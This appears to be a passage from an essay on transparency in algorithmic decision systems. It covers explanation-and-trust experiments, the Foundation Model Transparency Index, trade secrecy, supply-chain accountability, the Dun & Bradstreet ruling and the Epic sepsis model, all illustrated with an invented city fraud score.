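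A larger survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in fields including finance, health and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems. Most of the increase came through warmer attitudes, and less through changed beliefs about the systems, which is a little odd if explanations are supposed to work by informing people. Privacy concerns persisted.

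The amount of information can also matter. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) showed participants an automated loan-approval system and varied how much they learned about it. Some saw only which factors counted. Others also saw how much each factor counted, or what change would have reversed the decision. The amount of information affected how adequately informed people felt, and those who felt better informed tended to regard the system as more trustworthy. When asked what they wanted from an explanation, participants mentioned consistency with their own expectations. That preference is understandable but risky, because an explanation can match a person's expectations when both are wrong. For example, a caseworker who already suspects people who miss appointments would find it sensible for the fraud model to count missed appointments against them.

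Not every study finds that explanation raises trust. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2024), a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries, found no apparent effect of explainability on trust. People with more statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high and more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that they are more selective about when they rely on algorithms.

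### Noticing the system's mistakes

To learn whether people trust the right systems, an experimenter has to give them some outputs that are wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes work from the 1980s on operators who accepted plainly incorrect advice from automated aids and others who ignored advice they should have followed. Trust can be too high or too low, and measuring only how much people trust a system cannot show which.

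Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 fraud scores and either accepts or overrules each one. The invented figures below show how an explanation could lead the caseworker to trust the scores more and lose the ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores that the caseworker accepts | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong scores that the caseworker accepts | 50% | 95% |
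| Cases handled correctly if 80 of the 100 scores are right | 74 | 77 |
| Cases handled correctly if 50 of the 100 scores are right | 65 | 50 |

When most scores are right, the explanation slightly improves overall results because the caseworker overrules fewer correct scores. But the caseworker now accepts wrong scores as often as right ones, so nothing protects claimants if the model gets worse. A city that looked only at overall results would miss this risk.

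*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) came closest to testing the effect of seeing inside a model. Across its experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model combined its inputs, as in the two-input fraud formula, while others saw the same model as a black box. People who saw inside a simple model were better at predicting its output but did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers tentatively attributed to information overload. These models had at most a handful of inputs, so the result gives little reason to expect that a layperson would spot errors by looking at billions of weights.

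In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment on government decisions. They compared people who had no algorithm with people who received suggestions, some of them wrong, from either written business rules or machine learning. The algorithms led to more correct decisions overall. Explainable suggestions combined with experience helped people detect the incorrect ones, but even experienced participants missed some mistakes.

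More recent experiments measure how far people move towards bad advice. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants, showing them each applicant's CV and a suitability rating from an algorithm. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low, so an applicant who merited 80 would have received 48. Half the participants also saw explanations of the ratings. The researchers measured trust partly through behaviour, using the distance between each participant's rating and the algorithm's.

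The participants trusted the accurate ratings more and departed further from the inaccurate ones, apparently because a low rating beside a good CV surprised them. Explanations made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate ratings, but they kept people closer to the inaccurate ones. The researchers had hoped that explanations would help people notice the mismatch with the CV, but they seem to have persuaded people that the low rating had a basis. The researchers had registered a different model in advance and settled on surprise as the central mechanism only while writing the paper, so the role of surprise deserves less confidence than the comparison between accurate and inaccurate ratings.

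Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found that transparency had opposing effects on how often people gave up a correct first judgement for an AI's wrong one. Their 200 participants sorted items by price with AI advice, and some also saw which features had influenced the advice. Greater transparency directly reduced these switches. But it also made people regard the AI as more competent and feel that the responsibility lay more with it, and both perceptions were associated with more switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people used correct advice to fix their own mistakes. They assigned the explanations at random but only measured the two perceptions, so the evidence about those paths is weaker than a direct experiment on each would provide. The result helps to explain why studies of explanation disagree, since the balance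 between the opposing effects could easily differ from one task to another.

The kind of mistake matters too. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority designed an experiment on this for people who apply for credit cards. Its *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) sets out five cases: a correct acceptance, a correct rejection, and three errors, in which the algorithm used incorrect data, relied too heavily on one feature, or failed to consider a relevant feature. Participants had to judge whether each decision was correct. Someone who trusted every decision would get two of the five right, and someone who distrusted every decision would get three, so the regulator also planned to analyse each kind of case separately. The design called for 8,860 participants in four groups, enough to detect a difference of five percentage points.

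One group saw the applicant's data, the average for past applicants and the source of each figure, with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider all of it. A second saw only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect. A third saw both kinds of information, but only for those features, and a fourth also saw the decision rule. For a correctly rejected applicant, the first group's message listed six items, including four debt-collection accounts, an income of £21,117 and the use of 96% of the available credit. The second group's message listed only the debt-collection accounts. Applicants who get the long list can check each figure but cannot tell which ones counted, while those who get the short list know what counted but have to notice whether something important is missing. Even an applicant who reads the whole disclosure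 can therefore find one fault and miss another.

### What ratings of trust can show

In many of these experiments, the ratings changed although the system did not. Schoeffer and colleagues described one loan system to all their participants, and the systems in the prison and meal scenarios did not exist. If a rating can rise when the system has not changed, a high rating is weak evidence that the system is trustworthy. In the example of the invented caseworker, the explanation makes acceptance useless as evidence. Without the explanation, the caseworker accepts 80% of right scores and 50% of wrong ones, so acceptance gives the council some evidence that a score is right. With it, the caseworker accepts 95% of both.

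O'Neill returned to this point in a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, which mocks the advertiser's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong and recalls the professionals who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Polls of trust are popular because attitudes are easy to measure. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, not least because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are.

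Behaviour is often better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, but only where people have a choice. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. A survey of confidence and a record of decisions would have given different impressions of the same users. Neither would be much use for the resident, who cannot opt out of the fraud score and so does not show trust in it by continuing to claim benefits.

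The ratings are still informative when the people who give them can check the system. Hunsicker's participants had the CVs in front of them and trusted the accurate outputs more. This supports the best defence of disclosure, which is that lay users don't have to judge a system themselves because they can rely on experts who can, as most people do with medicines and bridges. In a later lecture, O'Neill argues similarly that good audit can help less expert people decide whether to trust, as when an investor looks for a clean audit or a parent looks at the school inspectors' report. On this view, the resident's inability to read the fraud model's code is no objection to disclosing it, provided someone competent reads it.

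The reply is a good one, but it holds only if the experts' verdict depends on how well the system works and the public's trust depends on that verdict. Experts can miss faults, and how many they find depends partly on their access. O'Neill pointed out in the Reith Lectures that relying on an adviser is itself an act of trust, which people can also misplace. The finding of Ostinelli and colleagues suggests a further danger, that people who feel reassured by an explanation they haven't read may feel equally reassured by an audit whose result they don't know. The city could reduce that danger by publishing what the auditor tested and which tests the system failed. Residents don't need to follow the code to understand that the fraud score wrongly flagged a third of the honest claimants in a test.

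## What do model providers keep secret, and are their reasons good?

Experts can judge a system on the public's behalf only if the companies behind it share some information about it. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which tracks what companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the one the fraud-score vendor rents.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which appeared in December 2025 and covers one flagship model from each of 13 companies.

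The Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. For example, a company earns the point for data size by saying how much data it used. It can sometimes earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions raised the scores by almost ten points on average. A point means that a company has said something specific, not that the statement is true or that the model is good.

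IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known companies were in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

Companies say least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages and subjects it covers. On average they earned 15% of the points for that topic, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' impact and 31% for how they acquired their data, but 69% for their policies on acceptable use. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a test score comes from memorised answers. According to Stanford HAI's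 *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), only IBM gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. The city could therefore expect to find out whether its model provider permits fraud scoring, but probably not what data the model was trained on.

### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model generated text, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four of the companies were new to the Index, and without them the 2025 average would be 49. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to write six of the 13, and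 those six companies scored about half as much as the others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Answers to the same question in both years are better evidence. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. Some companies clearly became more secretive, but the averages can't show by how much. Others became more open, with IBM's score rising from 64 and Writer's from 56.

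The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the same paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, not a new edition. The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so they may not match what the companies disclose about their current models.

Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for disclosing what went into their models, but IBM earned all 34, so a commercial company evidently can disclose this information and stay in business. However, IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by disclosing it.

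### Trade secrets and the cost of data

Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators: the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued more specifically that figures for computing power, combined with details of the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its approach. xAI has made the trade-secret argument in a lawsuit against California over the state's disclosure law.

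The argument has a sound economic basis, because training data are expensive to prepare but cheap to copy. IBM spent about $4 million of its $10 million on processing data, and it would have had less reason to do so if rivals could have used the result for free. Even a list of sources and filters might save a rival months of failed experiments.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply to this argument and to the one about gaming. They are law professors who study systems that make decisions about people. In their view, trade secrecy benefits society only where disclosure would stop innovators from recovering their investment, and often it would not. A company may profit from being first to market, or it may hold a patent. If a city commissions a custom fraud model, the price already covers development. The argument for secrecy is stronger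 for a product that a vendor sells to many cities.

Even then, it doesn't justify unlimited secrecy. Most trade secrets last only until a rival takes the product apart or invents the same thing independently. Both are difficult with a decision system, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of people and its owner may be the only one with the data. Something so hard to copy would normally be presumed in law to have been expensive to develop, but the owner may have acquired the data cheaply, as a by-product of other work. For example, other cities produced the old fraud cases by investigating claims at public expense.

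Cofone and Strandburg add that buyers often cannot judge the quality of such a system even after using it. Vendors then profit from whatever sells, whether or not it works well, so secrecy may protect investment in the wrong product. This is a strong reply to the vendor but a weaker one to the model provider, which may have spent a great deal on training methods that competitors could use at once.

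### Gaming a known rule

If the city announced that missed appointments raise the fraud score, a fraudster could attend every appointment and keep making false claims. The score would become less accurate, and the city would have to investigate more people to find the same amount of fraud. Tax authorities make a similar argument for keeping their audit criteria secret.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can happen, but only under four conditions. The score must be a loose enough stand-in for what the city wants to know. The claimant must be able to change the feature in question, which rules out age or a past conviction. The change must be worthwhile for the claimant. The change must also improve the score without making the claimant any more deserving of a good one.

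They illustrate this with a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it asks for ten hours of volunteering, anyone can qualify over a weekend or two. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone will fake it, because faking it takes as much work as being devoted. Accurate measures are therefore usually hard to game. The exceptions are measures that are accurate by coincidence. For example, police can identify a gang's members very well by watching who visits its hideout, until the gang learns about the surveillance and moves.

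Missed appointments are more like the ten hours. Claimants can easily change how many they miss, and the number has little to do with honesty, so the worry about gaming is real. But the same facts are also a reason to doubt that missed appointments belong in the score. Honest claimants could use the information too. A resident with a chronic illness could correct an error by sending the city a hospital letter before the next score.

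Cofone and Strandburg also say, correctly, that claimants cannot game the choice of training data, because the designer controls it. But that does not make the data safe to publish. A fraud ring with all the vendor's old cases could train its own model on them and learn which features raise the score. The ring could not do that with only a description of where the cases came from.

### Personal data, security and copyright

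Privacy gives the vendor a good reason not to publish its fraud cases, which describe real people's illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Cofone and Strandburg quote Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who noted in an earlier article that the law may forbid disclosing such data. Even membership access could do harm. If anyone could ask whether a name was in the data, employers could find out who had once been investigated for fraud. Documents about the data carry much less risk. The vendor could say which cities supplied the cases and how many claimants were over 60 without identifying anyone, provided the groups it reported were not too small.

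The security argument also depends on what is disclosed. Google told the Index's researchers that details of its training data could help people poison it by planting harmful examples where the company was likely to collect them. If a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to drop its safeguards, and the provider cannot take the copies back. These risks don't justify secrecy about everything related to security. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the Index's point for it. Wan and colleagues judge that such descriptions weaken security little, if at all.

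Copyright may be a stronger motive for secrecy than the reasons companies give in public. Wan and colleagues point out that current lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company that names its sources invites claims that are expensive to fight even when it is in the right, while rivals that say nothing avoid the expense. This explains why a company would keep quiet, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy. If the copying was unlawful, secrecy keeps authors from making valid claims. Even if it was lawful, disclosure could still lead to legal costs, but a rule that applied to every provider would at least keep those costs from falling only on companies that disclose voluntarily.

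### Why companies should not decide alone

Most of these reasons justify keeping some information secret but not the rest, so it matters who decides what to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the people who build and run decision systems should not be the ones to decide. They describe this as a principal-agent problem, the economic term for a situation in which an agent acts for a principal who cannot fully observe the agent's work. Here the public is the principal. A city acts for the public because the law delegates power to it. Private employers, lenders and landlords partly do so too, because laws against discrimination and unfair treatment require them to respect public aims in their decisions.

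When such agents design or buy a system, they may spend too little on accuracy because the mistakes harm other people, or they may work on the mistakes that attract blame and neglect the others. They can then use secrecy to hide those choices. Disclosure exposes them to lawsuits and criticism, while most of its benefits go to other people. A company that wants secrecy to hide poor work won't admit it, but can say that it fears gaming or competition. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that regulators and courts should not take such fears at face value, though they do not conclude that the fears are always false.

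A private company arguably does not owe the public the loyalty an agent owes a principal, and Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that the extent of these duties is contentious. But their argument doesn't depend much on calling the company an agent. It requires only that the company knows more than the people it affects and does not bear the full consequences of its mistakes.

### What error rates can reveal

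To separate good claims of secrecy from bad ones, Cofone and Strandburg start with what they think companies can nearly always disclose safely: the distribution of decisions across groups and the "error profile", the rate of each kind of mistake for each group. They call a decision positive if it is good for the person and false if it is wrong. In the city, a false negative is an honest claimant whom the score flags, and a false positive is a fraudulent claimant whom it clears. Many statisticians would use the terms the other way round.

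What happens next depends on the profile:

- If both error rates are low for every group, there is little reason to suspect the designer, and claims of trade secrecy carry the most weight.
- If both rates are high, the designer should normally have to disclose a great deal. There is little innovation to protect, and gaming can hardly make such a system much worse.
- If the rates are in between, the pattern matters. When one kind of error is much more common than the other, or when the groups fare differently, the company has to justify it. If it can't, it must disclose more.

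The third case shifts the burden of proof, so outsiders could see more without first showing that the company had done something wrong. Further disclosure could come in stages, starting with the sources of the data and how well they represent the people the system judges. The company could rebut the presumption at any stage.

Suppose three vendors offer the city a fraud score, and the city tests each score on 1,000 tenants and 1,000 homeowners. In each group, 800 people are honest and 200 are not. All the figures are invented.

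| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tenants flagged | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| Honest homeowners flagged | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Fraudulent tenants cleared | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| Fraudulent homeowners cleared | 4% | 55% | 15% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 tenants | 16 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 homeowners | 16 | 150 | 150 |

Vendor A makes few mistakes about either group, so under the test, the city has no reason to demand more for the sake of accountability. Vendor B is wrong about 15% of each group, but its mistakes fall more heavily on tenants. It flags 120 honest tenants and only 40 honest homeowners, while clearing 30 fraudulent tenants and 110 fraudulent homeowners. A report that gave only the 15% figure would make Vendor B look even-handed. Cofone and Strandburg cite the same pattern in COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its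 overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed Black defendants and helped white ones.

Vendor B would have to explain the difference. It might say that fraud by homeowners usually involves hidden savings, which the city's files don't show. That could be true, and the city would then have to decide whether to pay for better data. If the vendor had no good explanation, it would have to disclose more about its cases and its model. The risk of gaming would seem a weak reason for secrecy, since the vendor already clears more than half of the fraudulent homeowners.

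Vendor C is a less clear case. It treats the groups alike and makes both kinds of error at the same rate, so its error pattern creates no presumption against it. Cofone and Strandburg would still want some disclosure, because people who depend on benefits have little power to make a vendor improve a mediocre product. The city might also object to the equal error rates. If suspending an honest family's payments does more harm than missing a false claim, the score should flag fewer honest people, even if it misses more fraud.

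The table requires knowing who was honest, and the city may not know. It investigates only claims that score above 80, so it never learns how many of the others were fraudulent unless it also investigates a random sample of them. And if investigators look harder at tenants, the measured error rates will be skewed in the same way as the training data. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximate rates, as long as the company discloses how it obtained them. They would treat a company's failure to produce any rates as a warning, and regulators might ban such a system. Decisions by group are easier to count, and a marked difference between groups could also shift the burden of proof.

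Error rates can also differ without any neglect. If fraud were much more common in one group, a score of 80 could mean the same probability of fraud in both groups and still produce different error rates. This is a good reason to keep the presumption rebuttable. Vendor B could not rebut it this way, because fraud is equally common among the tenants and homeowners in the test.

Publishing error rates is also not quite as harmless as Cofone and Strandburg suggest. Homeowners would learn from Vendor B's figures that most fraud like theirs goes undetected, though not how to fool the score. The city might reasonably give that figure to the council first and publish it once the vendor had fixed the problem.

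The test also fits the vendor better than the model provider. Someone can count how often a fraud score is right or wrong, but the model behind it is also used to write letters and computer code, so it has no single error rate. For such systems, Cofone and Strandburg propose similar measures, such as gaps in performance between groups, but someone must first choose which task to measure. Their test could therefore justify a demand for the vendor's fraud cases more easily than a demand for everything the provider used in training.

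### Publication and confidential access

Claimants can game the score and competitors can copy it only if they see the material. If the city showed the score's features to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, or a judge examined them in private, both risks would be small unless someone leaked the features. These risks are therefore reasons not to publish the features, but weak reasons to refuse confidential access. The same is true of Google's worry about poisoning.

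Privacy remains a concern because the auditor is still a stranger reading people's files. The provider could reduce the intrusion by removing names, although a detailed case history can identify someone even without a name. Security also remains a concern if the auditor takes a copy of the weights, because thieves could then steal them from either the provider or the auditor. Letting the auditor work on the provider's computers avoids the second copy.

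Confidential access would also reduce the risk of copyright claims, but only because an auditor who found a copyrighted work in the training data could not tell its author. Auditors also have their own interests, especially if the company they examine pays them. For these reasons, Cofone and Strandburg treat publication as the ideal and would turn to intermediaries where publication would do real harm or the public could not interpret the material.

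## What can an organisation learn about a model it buys from a vendor?

The city buys the fraud score from the vendor, and the vendor rents the model from the provider. Because the city is not the provider's customer, the provider could answer every question its customers asked and still tell the city nothing. When a resident asks why a claim scored 91, the city has to answer, but it knows only what the vendor has told it and what it can find out by testing. The vendor, in turn, knows only what the provider has told it and what it can find out by testing.

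In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. This limits providers as well as customers. A provider may not know that a city is using its model to score welfare claims, so it cannot test the model for that purpose. The city knows its claimants but not how the provider trained the model. A sound risk assessment requires both kinds of knowledge, and in many cases nobody in the chain has both.

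Outsiders may be unable to find out which organisations are in an AI system's supply chain. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for links between organisations involved in AI. They collected more than 13,000 documents, which named about 9,700 organisations. But press releases and news reports leave out private deals, so a small vendor's contract with a city would probably not appear.

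Secrecy is only one reason why the user may not learn of a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds two more: a company may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when different companies' technologies work together. Suppose the provider's model treats "did not attend" in a caseworker's notes as a sign of evasiveness, and the vendor's software also counts missed appointments. One absence then raises the score twice. Neither company has made an obvious mistake, and neither would find the problem by examining its own part, so a duty to disclose known risks would not help.

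### Explanations passed along the chain

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied what happens when each company can explain only its own model. They used a common type of explanation, which estimates how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. Suppose the provider's model turns the caseworkers' notes into a suspicion rating, and the vendor's software turns that rating into the fraud score. To find the effect of one more missed appointment, the vendor multiplies two numbers:

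effect on score = change in score per point of suspicion × change in suspicion per missed appointment

If the true numbers are 4 and 3, the true effect is 4 × 3 = 12. But each company has to estimate its number by trying slightly different inputs. If both estimates are 10% too high, the vendor gets 4.4 × 3.3 ≈ 14.5, which is 21% too high. A third company with the same error would raise the combined error to 33%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but a company that sees only its own link cannot tell whether the errors have compounded or cancelled.

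For a chain of *d* models in a row, Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared error of the combined explanation:

error at the end ≤ *C*₃^(*d*−1) × error at the start + *C*₄ × (1 + *C*₃ + … + *C*₃^(*d*−2))

The constants *C*₃ and *C*₄ depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the estimates are. When *C*₃ is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. This limit is a worst case, so a particular chain may do much better.

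The researchers also simulated chains of small neural networks with 12 input features and compared the combined explanations with explanations computed from the whole system at once. The two diverged more as the chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. Someone who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, so the simulations are weak evidence of how large the error would be in a real product.

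The vendor could avoid the problem by treating the whole product as a black box, submitting hundreds or thousands of slightly altered versions of a claim and seeing how the final score changes. Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies would seldom do this because it can multiply the provider's fees by a hundred or more. The expense is a good reason not to do it for every claim, but a weaker one when a resident contests a suspended payment.

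### When the provider changes the model

Many vendors don't have a copy of the model they use. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the vendor's software sends it requests over the internet. This means the provider can change the model after the city has tested the product.

Suppose the city tests the fraud score on 10,000 claims in January and finds that 400 score above its threshold of 80 and another 300 score above 75 but not above 80. In June the provider replaces the model, and every score rises by five points. The city now sends 700 claims to investigators instead of 400, although its threshold and claimants are the same. The January results apply only to the old model.

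Even a trivial change in a model's output can break a product that depends on it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A human reader would have ignored the marks, but a product that passed the answers straight to another program would have stopped working.

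Cobbe and colleagues note that providers' terms of service often reserve the right to change or withdraw a model at will. Customers may not notice a change, or may lack the means to test the product again. The vendor may also be unable to undo the change, which Hopkins and colleagues define as a situation where no adjustment to the vendor's own part of the system can restore the old behaviour. For example, if the new model gives the same suspicion rating to people who missed an appointment because they were in hospital and people who simply stayed away, the vendor's software cannot use the rating to tell the two groups apart.

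Improvements to a base model can also cause problems for the companies that build on it. Hopkins and colleagues studied base models that developers had trained to meet a standard of fairness between groups. A company that adapted such a model could undo this constraint only by giving up something else it wanted. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed until they retire them, which gives the vendor time to test the next one. A vendor that downloads a model's weights and runs the model itself avoids changes by the provider, but the city must then watch for changes by the vendor.

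### The Dun & Bradstreet case

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, tested what a person can demand when an organisation turns them down based on another organisation's score. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

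CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. That decision became final, but the company gave CK nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that she already had enough information, so CK went to court again.

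Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the data used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

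The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might suffice. If the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain the difference.

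The two-input fraud formula shows why such an answer can be more useful than a formula. It multiplies missed appointments by 11 and changes of address by 2, then adds the results, so a resident with seven of each scores 77 + 14 = 91. The city could tell the resident, "With six missed appointments instead of seven, your score would have been 80, and we would not have investigated." The resident would then know to look for a hospital letter excusing one of the missed appointments. A patient reader could work this out from a formula with two inputs, but nobody could do so from the billions of weights in a language model.

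The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

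The ruling also addresses part of the problem that arises when one company uses a score calculated by another. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court had already held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the company that calculated her score, as well as from the phone company that used it.

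It is less clear how much further up the chain a person could take a request for information. If the provider only handles data on the vendor's behalf, the resident may have no such claim against it. But the GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand information from companies in that role, so an authority could pursue a question that the resident could not. An authority or court may also be the only one able to check the answer. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, and without something like it, CK would have trouble telling a true explanation from a false but plausible one. She had also waited more than five years since the Austrian court first ruled that the company owed her more information.

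### The Epic sepsis model

An organisation can sometimes find out whether a product works without learning how it works. Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. The software included a score that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used this score. The model behind it was proprietary, and there was little independent evidence about it.

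Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold studied, the score missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

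These results came from one hospital system, and Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the score before using it. Part of the gap may also come from different ways of deciding when sepsis begins, since counting alarms that sound after doctors have started treatment makes a score look better. In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

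Wong and colleagues found the weakness without needing the formula or the training data, by comparing the scores with the hospital's own records of who had developed sepsis. Vendors often lack such records, so the buyer can sometimes judge better than the seller how well a product works locally. The city could run the same kind of test if it also investigated a random sample of low-scoring claims.

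### What the law makes companies tell their customers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires disclosure at each stage of the supply chain. Since August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model has had to give companies that build it into their products documentation of its abilities and limits, the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected the data. The provider must also publish a separate summary of the training data. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many systems used to decide on welfare benefits, must give the organisation that deploys it instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The duties for high-risk systems start later than those for general-purpose models.

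Cobbe and colleagues criticised the original proposal for the Act because a customer that used an AI service for a new high-risk purpose would have become responsible for how someone else built it. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate with such a customer and supply the information it needs, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A provider can do that with a sentence in its terms. The Act also protects trade secrets, so a vendor and the provider it buys from may still disagree about how much the vendor needs to know.

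Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about medical AI, describes a more detailed American rule that is about to end. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developers validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. A hospital considering a sepsis score could use them to ask how the vendor defined sepsis.

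The rule had gaps. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that it applied to tools supplied as part of the certified software. The agency in charge also dropped a proposal for the software to clearly indicate when attributes from other companies were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A hospital might therefore not learn that one of those companies had never provided the information.

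In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology abolished the requirement with effect from 28 December. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the agency dropped much of the deregulation it had proposed in December 2025, removing 14 of the 60 criteria for certified software instead of 34. But it still removed the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

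### Do customers use the information?

Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed removing them. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose products and oversee their safety. The California Attorney General (2026) also objected, calling transparency the building block for accountability.

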